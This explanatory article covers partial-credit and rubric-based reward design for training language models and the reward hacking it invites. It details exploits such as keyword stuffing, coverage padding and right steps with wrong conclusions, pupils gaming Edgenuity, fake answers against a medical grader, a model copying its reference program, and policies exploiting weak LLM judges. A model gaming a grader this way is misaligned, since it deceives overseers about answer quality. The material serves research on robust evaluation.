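# Partial-credit grading against reference solutions and the exploits it invites

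## How points are awarded against a reference solution

Partial-credit grading scores an answer by how much of a reference solution it contains. The reference solution is a worked answer that the grader takes as correct and draws its points from. The grader may award these points for a step, a fact or a checklist item, and any score it builds from them between zero and full marks is partial credit. A teacher grades this way when she gives three marks out of five for a sound method with a mistake in the last line, and so do many of the programs that now grade language models' answers.

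These scores matter most in reinforcement learning, where a language model (the policy) answers many questions, a grader gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. Training optimizes only the reward, so a habit that earns points without improving the answers will become more common once it appears. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality its designers had in mind stays the same or falls.

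*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways that grading with a checklist can give an answer too much credit. The judge (the model or program that decides whether an answer meets an item) may credit items that a stronger judge would reject. Or the judge may apply the checklist correctly, but the checklist leaves out something that matters.

The simplest alternative is binary grading, which gives an answer 1 if its final result is right and 0 otherwise. Take the question "Which is denser, ice or liquid water, and why?" The reference solution might be that hydrogen bonds hold the molecules of ice in an open lattice, so the same mass fills a larger volume as ice, which makes liquid water denser. A binary grader checks only whether the answer is "liquid water." Binary graders are common in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare two results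 or run a set of tests.

Binary grading takes little effort, but it ignores the quality of the reasoning. It gives full marks to a coin-flip guess at the ice question half the time and no marks to a careful derivation with one slip. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) checked 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and found that 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions were correct. Binary grading gives those steps no credit. Many questions, such as requests for medical advice, also have no single final result to compare.

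### Terms, steps and checklists

A program can turn a reference solution into points by looking for its words. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, have a language model list the key points that an answer must address and then, for each point, pull keywords of one or two words from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference text. During training a pattern search finds the same keywords in the policy's answer and keeps their order and repetitions. The score for a key point is

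$$\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of the two keyword lists}}{\text{length of the longer list}}$$

where a common subsequence is a run of keywords that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference on ice yields "hydrogen bonds, lattice, volume" and an answer mentions "lattice, hydrogen bonds, volume". The longest shared run has two keywords, so the answer scores 2/3. Repeating a keyword lengthens the answer's list and lowers the score. The content reward is the mean over all key points, and Jiang and colleagues average it with a style reward from small programs that check features such as length and formatting.

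Matching steps tracks an answer's reasoning more closely than matching words. In *R1-VL*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models that answer questions about images. They prompted GPT-4 to extract the key steps of each reference solution, mostly variables and equations, and to write each step in several equivalent forms, so that "6/3 = 2" also matches "6 divided by 3 equals 2". If $k$ is the share of key steps that an answer matches, the answer scores $1 + 0.1k$ when its final result is right, $0.1k$ when the result is wrong, and 0 when it gives no result. An answer that matches three of six key steps scores 1.05 if its result is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave wrong answers partial credit to provide a training signal on questions that the model could not yet solve.

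Text matching of this kind has trouble with valid solutions that take a different route. A language model can match more flexibly. The proof grader in *QED-Nano* (2026), for instance, uses a 0-to-7-point marking scheme, with instructions to map a different but valid method onto the equivalent checkpoints. If the final answer is wrong, the instructions allow credit only for correct intermediate reasoning, and they bar credit for unsupported claims.

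The most general approach is to have a language model write a rubric from the reference solution. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring answers to one question. A criterion can be anything a judge can check, such as a fact, a step, a warning, or a tone.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, made this a training method. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o a question with its reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, each of which a judge could check without outside knowledge. The rubrics covered about 20,000 prompts in medicine and another 20,000 in science, and averaged 7.5 criteria per question.

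Every criterion belongs to one of four categories. Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness, Optional criteria cover helpful style or extra depth, and Pitfall criteria cover common mistakes. For training, Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. They also treated pitfalls as positive statements ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

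With explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and returns $c_j = 1$ if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the normalised weighted sum

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the number of criteria. This is additive aggregation. A rubric with one criterion, "the final result matches the reference", gives back binary grading, so Gunjal and colleagues treat the binary case as a special case of theirs.

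One of their medical examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer computes the full deficit as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150 mEq, because rapid overcorrection is itself a risk. The rubric has two Essential criteria (the formula and the recommendation of about 150 mEq), three Important, one Optional and one Pitfall. Their training weights add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends 400 mEq but meets the other six criteria would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A one-line answer that gives only the right dose would score 1.0/5.3, or 0.19. A binary grader that checked the dose would give the first answer 0 and the second 1.

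The instructions for writing medical rubrics describe an Essential criterion as one whose absence makes the response invalid, but the formula doesn't enforce this. A response that misses the dose loses 19% of the reward and can still get the other 81% from the other criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the resulting incentive. If $p_j$ is the probability that the policy meets criterion $j$, the expected reward is the weighted sum of these probabilities, so meeting a criterion adds the same reward however hard it is to meet. Where the weights are equal, a correct decision on how urgently a patient needs care earns as many points as a reminder to drink water. The reminder takes almost no effort, and a policy that maximises expected reward has no reason to prefer the decision. Conjunctive grouping, which awards points for a group of criteria only when an answer meets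 all of them, prevents the policy from substituting easy criteria for hard ones within the group. The argument concerns the objective and does not prove that training will lead the policy to favour easy criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the answer and the whole list at once and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. The program rescales this rating to the range 0 to 1. The judge may or may not let a good explanation make up for a wrong dose, and nobody can tell from the score how it weighted the items on the list.

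Implicit aggregation gave the best results in training runs that started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Compared with training on a judge's 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its advantage was smaller over a judge that rated answers directly against the reference answer, also without a rubric. Using one fixed list of generic criteria for every question worked less well than writing criteria for each question.

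A further experiment, on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, measured the effect of the reference itself. Policies scored 35.9% when the rubric writer had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it had not, while rubrics by human experts gave 34.8%. Changes to the rubric's design had modest effects. Using only Essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, removing the pitfalls, which penalize mistakes, left it at 37.2%, and removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls made no measurable difference because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

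It is unclear how much these gains reflect better answers. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and evaluation. A policy could therefore have scored well on both by learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini favors, or answers that cover more points. GPQA-Diamond gives no credit for coverage, so its 7% gain, though smaller, is clearer evidence of better answers.

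### HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, with rubrics written by 262 physicians. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for content an answer should avoid.

*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes how the score is calculated. A judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. The program adds up the points of all the criteria met, divides by the sum of the positive points alone, and clips the result to the range 0 to 1. If a rubric has criteria worth 10, 5, 5 and −8, an answer that meets the 10, one of the 5s and the −8 scores (10 + 5 − 8)/20 = 0.35. This is additive aggregation again, now with real deductions, and an answer can offset a deduction by meeting more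 criteria. If a developer uses the rule as a reward, clipping removes the penalty for further harm once the deductions outweigh the points earned.

HealthBench mixes two kinds of criteria. Most are specific to one conversation, but 34 consensus criteria recur across conversations and cover matters such as whether an answer refers an emergency clearly. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI-written search summaries on 3,474 HealthBench questions. Of the 41,180 criteria for those questions, 35,028 were specific to one conversation and 6,152 were instances of consensus criteria. About 30% of the total described content to avoid. The split lets experimenters train a policy on conversation-specific criteria and test it on the physicians' consensus.

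A later version, HealthBench Professional, adjusts each score for response length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes. The original does not, and its scoring mostly adds points, so a longer answer has more chances to earn them.

### How GRPO turns points into training

A reward changes a policy only through the algorithm that uses it. The experiments of Jiang, Zhang and Gunjal and their colleagues all rest on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method. For each question the policy writes a group of answers: 64 in that first paper, 16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*, four in *R1-VL*. GRPO then compares the answers with one another. The advantage of answer $i$ is

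$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, or spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero.

The table shows the advantages under different rewards for a group of four answers to a hard question. In every row but the last, all four answers have a wrong final result. In the last row, one answer is right and earns a full point on top of its partial credit, as under Zhang and colleagues' rule.

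| Reward | Rewards of the four answers | Mean | Spread | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Partial credit | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.173 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| Partial credit × 0.1 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.0173 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| Partial credit × 0.1, first answer right | 1.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.428 | +1.73, −0.61, −0.61, −0.51 |

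With binary rewards, the policy learns nothing from this question. Partial credit is attractive mainly because it provides a contrast between answers. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists a design requirement under GRPO that rewards should differ whenever answers differ in quality.

When every answer in a group fails, partial credit alone determines the advantages, whatever its weight. A developer who distrusts partial credit can't reduce its influence in such a group by multiplying it by 0.1, as the third row shows. The multiplication shrinks the distances from the mean and the spread by the same factor, so the division cancels it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *ViRA* that multiplying all rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the advantages unchanged. The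 small weight reduces the influence of partial credit only in groups where at least one answer succeeds. In the last row, the advantage of the wrong answer with the most partial credit falls from +1.73 to −0.51, because the full point for a right result now accounts for most of the spread.

An answer that beats three equal ones gets +1.73 regardless of the size of its lead, whether it scores 0.6 or 0.21 against their 0.2. Under binary grading, a right answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only +1. So a wrong answer that matches one more keyword than the others in its group can be reinforced more strongly than a correct answer to an easier question.

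Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed this cancellation in training. The experiments gave agents in a simulated household a small extra reward for predicting what they would see next. This reward did not involve a reference solution, but the same algebra applies. Runs with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed, with the agents succeeding at their tasks 1% of the time or less at the end. Removing only the division by the spread brought the agents back level with those that had never received the extra reward. The cancellation depends on the small reward accounting for most of the differences within the group. If the answers also differ in, say, a formatting penalty of similar size, the coefficient regains some influence.

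Dividing by the spread is much safer with binary rewards (0 or 1). *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training recommender systems, calculates that with such rewards and a group of eight, the division changes the relative weight of different questions by a factor of at most 1.51. Fractional rewards have no such tight limit because their spread can be tiny, though the paper calls extreme amplification a worst case, not the typical outcome. Dividing by a tiny spread also magnifies a judge's inconsistency. If two equally good answers score 0.20 and 0.21 because the judge graded a minor point inconsistently, GRPO treats the difference as real. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved results with dense, noisy rewards and made little difference with sparse, noise-free ones.

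### Three exploits

If partial credit can be the entire signal on hard questions, it matters how a policy can earn it without answering well. The ice question illustrates all three known ways.

Coverage padding means adding material because it may match a criterion, whether or not the question calls for it. For example, an answer might read, "Liquid water is denser. Salt water is denser still, ice melts at 0 °C, lakes freeze from the top down, and icy pavements call for good boots." The weighted sum encourages this because it measures only recall, the information-retrieval term for the share of the wanted content that is present. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) points out that an answer can have high recall and still contain a lot of low-quality material.

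Keyword stuffing means including the expected terms without the claims or reasoning they should express. For example, the answer "Hydrogen bonds, lattice, volume" earns a full content score under the subsequence rule above if those are the three keywords. Similarly, the emotion-recognition model in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) began listing many emotion words, because synonyms did not lower its score and each extra word raised the chance of a match.

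The third exploit attaches correct-looking steps to a wrong conclusion: "Hydrogen bonds hold ice in an open lattice, so the same mass fills a larger volume. Ice is therefore denser." A grader that matches steps against the reference would find all of them except the conclusion. This exploit is the hardest of the three to condemn outright, because an honest student who slips at the end writes the same answer and deserves some of the marks. It becomes reward hacking when training makes such answers more common without making correct ones more common.

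Binary grading gives no credit for padding or, if its check of the result is sound, for a wrong conclusion, but it is not necessarily the safer choice. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write fast programs for graphics chips, ran into frequent cheating with a smaller model that could not do the task. The model copied the reference program it was supposed to improve. The project's explanation was that when honest attempts all fail, the hacked ones are likely to be the only ones with a positive reward, and normalisation then reinforces them disproportionately. Partial credit for honest progress might have helped the honest attempts compete, but it would also have attached points to every intermediate item, and some of those items would have been easy to fake. Denser credit could therefore reduce reward hacking, or move it from the final result to the steps, terms and checklist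 items that now carry points. The reward rises in either case, so an experiment has to score the same answers by a measure that the policy never trained on.

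## Keyword matching in school software and in model training

Pupils were stuffing keywords into their answers before researchers trained language models on keyword scores. In September 2020, Monica Chin reported in The Verge that pupils were getting full marks on Edgenuity, an online class platform, by typing lists of likely terms. More than 20,000 US schools used the platform, according to Privacy International's summary of her article, *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*.

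One of the pupils was the son of Dana Simmons, a historian at the University of California. The program graded his first short-answer homework within seconds and gave it 50 out of 100. Simmons worked out by trial and error what the program rewarded, and her son then got 100% on every assignment. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes the method from her tweets: two full sentences followed by "a word salad of all possibly applicable keywords". One question asked how Constantinople's location helped it grow rich. His answer, reproduced in the education blog post *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (Curmudgucation, 2020), has two sensible sentences about seas and trade routes and then the words "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa". He usually took such words from the article or video behind the question, according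 to the excerpt from Chin's report in Slashdot's *These Students Figured Out Their Tests Were Graded by AI* (2020).

Two pupils at other schools pasted the question itself into the answer box, since it was likely to contain some of the keywords. One of them got full credit "pretty much every time", according to the passage from The Verge quoted in Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*.

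According to Edgenuity's website, as quoted by The Independent, an answer to a question scored automatically by keyword got 0% if it contained none of the keywords and 100% if it contained at least one. The program therefore gave no partial credit within a question, and the boy's 50 may simply mean that half of his answers contained no keyword. Because wrong guesses carried no penalty, listing more words improved a student's chance of full marks. If each guessed word has a 20% chance of being a keyword, independently of the others, one word earns full marks 20% of the time and seven words earn them $1 - 0.8^7$, or 79%, of the time.

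Edgenuity did not answer The Verge's requests for comment. In a statement to the public radio programme *Here & Now*, quoted by Curmudgucation, it said the algorithms were not meant to "supplant" grading by teachers, "only to provide scoring guidance to teachers". Teachers could override the marks, but pupils complained that they didn't, and one told The Verge that if teachers were reading the answers, they didn't care. Only a handful of pupils gave these accounts, and short answers were a small part of their work. But the exploit follows directly from the published rule, so there is little reason to doubt that it worked.

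### The list rule

Human examiners also meet pupils who write down everything that might be right, and British exam boards have a rule for it. AQA's *GCSE Biology 8461/2H Paper 2 Higher Tier Mark scheme* (2023), for an exam that English pupils take at about 16, states the principle as "right + wrong = wrong". AQA's *Mark scheme GCSE Biology 8461/1F* (2025) keeps the same wording. When a question asks for a set number of responses and the pupil gives more, each error cancels one correct response. One example asks for two magnetic materials, for two marks, and "Iron, steel, tin" earns only one because tin is wrong. Save My Exams' *Questions with Specific Instructions (AQA A Level Biology)*, a revision guide, calls this the "list rule" and advises pupils not to add answers "just in case".

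The rule removes the incentive to add an extra guess. Suppose a pupil is sure of one magnetic material and has a hunch about another. If the hunch is right, she already has both marks, so a correct third answer adds nothing and a wrong one loses her a mark. If the hunch is wrong, she has one mark. A correct third answer leaves her with one, because the wrong hunch now cancels it, and a wrong third answer takes her to zero.

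WJEC, the Welsh exam board, has a blunter version for paper questions with tick boxes. Examiners deduct one mark for every tick beyond the number requested, to a minimum of zero, according to WJEC's *Understanding assessment instructions*. A candidate who is asked to tick three statements and ticks four, including all three correct ones, gets two marks.

To apply AQA's rule, an examiner has to tell a wrong extra from a harmless one. In another AQA example, the question asks for the pH of an acidic solution. "Red, 5" earns the mark and "green, 5" does not, because the mark scheme treats "red" as neutral and "green" as an error. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* uses NOT for a wrong answer that cancels a right one and IGNORE for an answer that the examiner should disregard. A program that only looks for expected keywords can't make this distinction between "Gaul"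 and "good boots", because its list contains only right terms.

### Attacks on a medical exam grader

More capable software can have the same weakness. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which runs medical exams in the United States, also treats a response that mixes right and wrong diagnoses as incorrect. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a grading program called ACTA could enforce this rule. ACTA turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar response that a human has already graded, and copies that grade if the two are similar enough. On real answers, it had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed correct answers and false acceptances) of 0.98 out of 1.

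They then wrote fake answers that a student who doesn't know the diagnosis might try: random words from the case description, a summary of the case by ChatGPT, and a correct diagnosis mixed with plausible wrong ones. The table gives the share of fakes that each grader accepted as correct. GPT-4 graded a sample of 100 fakes of each kind.

| Fake answer | ACTA | ACTA trained on all three kinds | ACTA trained on the other two kinds | GPT-4 |
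|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the case description | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Right and wrong diagnoses mixed | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

Mixed answers were by far the most successful against ACTA. An answer that names the right disease and two wrong ones still resembles one that names only the right disease, and ACTA has no step to check for contradictions. An earlier NBME study by Baldwin and colleagues, which Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues summarise, found that listing several answers succeeded 57% of the time, while strategies that drew only on the case description succeeded 6% to 16% of the time.

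Adding labelled fakes to ACTA's training data helped a lot, and some of the benefit carried over to kinds of fake that weren't in that data. The benefit didn't carry over to random words from the case, where the acceptance rate rose from 6.1% to 6.7%.

GPT-4 had the opposite profile. It caught almost all the mixed answers but accepted 11% of the random words, often because it worked out the diagnosis from the question and then read it into the response. It also accepted "Man on anti-malaria drugs shows signs of hemolysis" where the correct answer was hemolysis due to G6PD deficiency, an inherited enzyme disorder. The response names the symptom and leaves out the cause. (Policies trained on medical rubrics can earn points in a similar way, by naming an item without analysing it.)

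The researchers made all these fakes from recipes fixed in advance. A policy in training is harder to defend against because its outputs keep shifting towards whatever scores best. Even if a grader resists the known tricks, the policy may find a new one that works.

### Counting keywords in training

Jiang and colleagues deliberately took this risk when they built a keyword-based reward for their method, RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards). It scores content with the subsequence rule, comparing an answer's keywords with the reference's, one key point at a time. The full method uses three reference answers per question and scores each key point by its best match among them.

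Their main test used the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They trained it with GRPO on 10,000 prompts and averaged its scores on five benchmarks of open-ended writing and instruction following. They also trained versions with parts of the reward removed or replaced.

| Reward | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 9.6 |
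| Random numbers | 11.0 |
| Share of keywords present, plus style | 17.8 |
| Style only | 18.1 |
| BLEU | 23.8 |
| Subsequence rule only | 28.3 |
| Subsequence rule, plus style | 31.1 |

The policy averaged 31.1 with the subsequence rule. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the rule with the share of keywords that appear in the answer, the average fell to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 of a policy with no content reward. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical requests, the win rate against an older GPT-4 model fell from 35.3% to 8.5%. Both runs used the same keywords, so the better results came from the better matching rule.

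The choice of keywords mattered much less. A policy trained on random words from the reference, excluding very common ones, still averaged 27.0, far better than one trained on carefully chosen keywords with the simple count.

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for the collapse. The simple count ignores the order of the keywords, and it encourages very long answers that include as many of them as possible. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them because the subsequence rule changes the treatment of both order and repetition.

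The long answers appeared even though the style reward, which usually includes a length check, was still in place. The weights may explain this, since content and style each make up half of the reward. If the length check carries a quarter of the style score, an answer that runs too long loses 0.125, while raising coverage from half of the keywords to all of them gains 0.25. A policy that maximises the total reward would therefore accept the length penalty in order to cover more keywords.

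### What the subsequence rule changes

Take a key point whose reference keywords are a, b, c, d, in that order.

| Keywords in the answer | Share present | Subsequence rule |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a, b, c, d | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| a, b, c, d, a, b, c, d | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| d, c, b, a | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| a, b, c, d, spread over 500 other words | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The simple count gives full marks to every answer that contains all four keywords. The subsequence rule halves the score of the answer that lists them twice, because the common subsequence has four items while the longer list has eight. It cuts the reversed list's score to a quarter, because the common subsequence has only one keyword. The rule also indirectly penalizes rambling, since a long answer that stays on its subject tends to repeat the subject's main terms.

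While an answer contains fewer keywords than the reference, however, the divisor stays at the length of the reference list, so adding a keyword can raise the score but can't lower it. For example, an answer with "a, c" scores 0.5. Adding b at the end leaves the score at 0.5, and adding d after that raises it to 0.75. Up to that length, a policy has the same reason to add likely terms as Simmons's son had.

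Order is also a weak test for short lists. A random arrangement of two keywords is correct half the time and scores 0.5 otherwise, while a random arrangement of four is correct one time in 24. The rule compares order only within a key point, so the policy can put the key points in any order.

Words that are not keywords don't affect the score, whether they are useful explanation, padding or false statements, because the pattern search skips them. This is the reverse of the exam boards' list rule, which cancels marks for wrong extras but not for neutral ones. If "trade" is a keyword for the Constantinople question and "Gaul" is not, an answer can lose points for saying "trade" too often but not for mentioning Gaul. The search also ignores negation, so "Ice has no hydrogen bonds, no lattice and no extra volume" matches the ice question's three keywords as well as the correct explanation does.

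A bare list of keywords in the right order therefore still scores 1.0 for content. Only the style reward, which consists of three to six weighted checks for each reference, counts against it. A bare list that fails all of these checks gets a total reward of 0.5. A list with enough filler and the right headings could pass them all and get 1.0. The instructions for writing the checks exclude factual content, so neither half of the reward tests whether a sentence is true.

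The policy does not seem to have exploited this gap. Without the style reward, nothing in the score discouraged bare lists, and the policy still averaged 28.3. It is unlikely to have reached that average by writing lists, since most of the benchmarks use GPT-4.1-mini to judge whole answers. One reason is that the policy has to predict both the keywords and their order without seeing the reference, and writing a normal explanation is probably the easiest way to do that. Another is that GRPO can reinforce only what the policy already writes occasionally, and the training objective penalized moving far from the original model. The training made a single pass through the 10,000 prompts, so a policy trained for longer might still learn to exploit the gap.

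Jiang and colleagues also cite answer length as a sign that their reward resists hacking. Under their reward, length rose early in training, then fell and settled, whereas answers kept getting longer under a learned reward model (a network that predicts human preferences). This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores, because the style reward checks length directly, so a policy can raise its reward by matching the reference's length.

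Adding keywords can't raise a model's score on tests with a single correct answer. On four such tests, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, the average score rose from 65.7 before training to 70.0 after it. Learning to match keywords therefore did not damage the model's other abilities, though these tests can't show whether its longer answers contain padding.

### BLEU as a reward

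BLEU is an older way to compare a text with a reference, originally for machine translation. It counts all the words, so nobody has to choose keywords. In its usual form the score is

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the answer's runs of $n$ words that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ the length of the reference. A run counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so repetition doesn't pay. The factor on the left penalises answers that are shorter than the reference.

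BLEU closes both gaps in the subsequence rule. Surplus words lower the score because they add runs that match nothing. A bare list scores almost zero because it is too short. For seven words against a reference of 100, the left-hand factor is about 0.000002.

BLEU was still the weaker reward, although Chang and colleagues had proposed it for this purpose in 2025 and called it surprisingly effective. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the policy trained on BLEU averaged 23.8, well above the untrained model's 9.6 but below the 26.7 that the same model reached by imitating reference answers to the same prompts. The full keyword method averaged 31.1, but part of its 7.3-point lead over BLEU comes from a style reward that the BLEU run did not have. The subsequence rule alone is a fairer comparison, and it averaged 28.3, which is 4.5 points above BLEU. With Llama 3.1 8B, a model that had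 already learned to follow instructions, BLEU training lowered the average from 40.9 to 39.4, while the full keyword method raised it to 46.3.

The likely reason is that BLEU gives a phrase such as "one of the most" as much weight as the name or date that answers the question. It also penalises a good answer for using different wording. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user asking whether Facebook changed its corporate name. The policy trained on BLEU wrote a long paragraph that denied this but also mentioned the announcement of a new name in October 2021. Their own policy answered correctly and more briefly. But this is one example that they chose, and their rule would not have caught the mistake either, because "Facebook did not become Meta Platforms in 2021" contains the same names and date, in the same order, as the true statement.

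Spotting that mistake requires a judge that understands the sentence. Jiang and colleagues also tried such a judge, using GPT-4o-mini to grade each answer against a checklist, as in Gunjal and colleagues' method. The resulting policy averaged 28.3, the same as the policy trained on the subsequence rule alone.

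## Checklist rewards under weak and strong judges

A judge that reads whole sentences can reject "Ice has no hydrogen bonds", which a keyword search can't. But the judge also makes mistakes, and training gives the policy thousands of chances to find them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, measured how much reward a policy earns from these mistakes and tested whether a stronger judge solves the problem.

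They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in four runs, using a weak and a strong judge for each of two subjects, medicine and science. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The questions came from *RubricHub* (2026), which contains about 110,000 questions with machine-written rubrics, averaging more than 30 criteria per medical question. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the trained policies' answers against the same criteria.

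Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 questions in each field. The table gives the two kinds of error as shares of all verdicts.

| Judge | Field | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
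| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Both judges err mostly by being generous, as did the five other candidates outside the panel. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, finds this to be the general pattern. Generous errors are the dangerous kind in training, because the policy is rewarded for whatever triggered them and will repeat it.

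The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field, its members had macro-F1 scores (an average of accuracy measures for "met" and "not met") between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel did. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The human labels therefore support the panel's ranking of the two judges, but the panel may make some of the same mistakes as the judges it checks. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning models also learned to fool the stronger judge used as the check.

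### The exploitation rate

During training, Mahmoud and colleagues saved copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and looked at the criteria for which the training judge had newly started to give credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{all newly credited criteria}}$$

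If the judge newly credits 20 criteria and all three panel members reject 13 of them, the rate is 65%. A criterion that only two members reject does not count, so the measure is conservative.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stays between 15% and 21% | stays between 19% and 28% |

Ordinary grading error could explain most of the starting level of 39%, so that level alone doesn't show that the policy was exploiting the judge. By the panel's standard, the untrained model earned about a quarter of the available medical points, so suppose it meets 25 of 100 criteria. With the error rates above, GPT-4o-mini would miss about 7 of those and wrongly credit about 10 others, so 10 of its 28 credits, or 36%, would be false before any training. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives 5 out of 27,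 or 19%, which is within its range throughout the medical run. These estimates are rough, since newly credited criteria are not a random sample of all credited ones, but they suggest that the strong judge's rate is mostly ordinary error and that the weak judge's climb to 65% has another cause.

Part of the explanation is that the real gains ran out. By the panel's grading, the medical policy under the weak judge rose from 0.246 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, still well above where it started. But GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising until close to the end. Once a policy stops meeting more criteria, most of the new credit can only come from the judge's mistakes. The 65% therefore describes the last stretch of training and doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's total score was false.

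HealthBench gave a similar result, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 1,000 conversations that the policies had not trained on.

| Training judge | Untrained | Best checkpoint | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.214 | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.277 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.214 | 0.319 (step 350) | 0.316 |

The policy with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gain after its peak, while the policy with the strong judge kept nearly all of it.

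Larger policies did not exploit the weak judge less. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions scored higher with the panel than the 7-billion version, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. These extra runs are reassuring because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so small differences between runs deserve little weight, though the gap between 65% and 21% is large.

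### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a sentence on each false credit, explaining which requirement the judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into three groups. One criterion from the medical rubrics can illustrate all three groups. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood.

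| Error | Share of false credits | An answer that might wrongly earn the point |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." |
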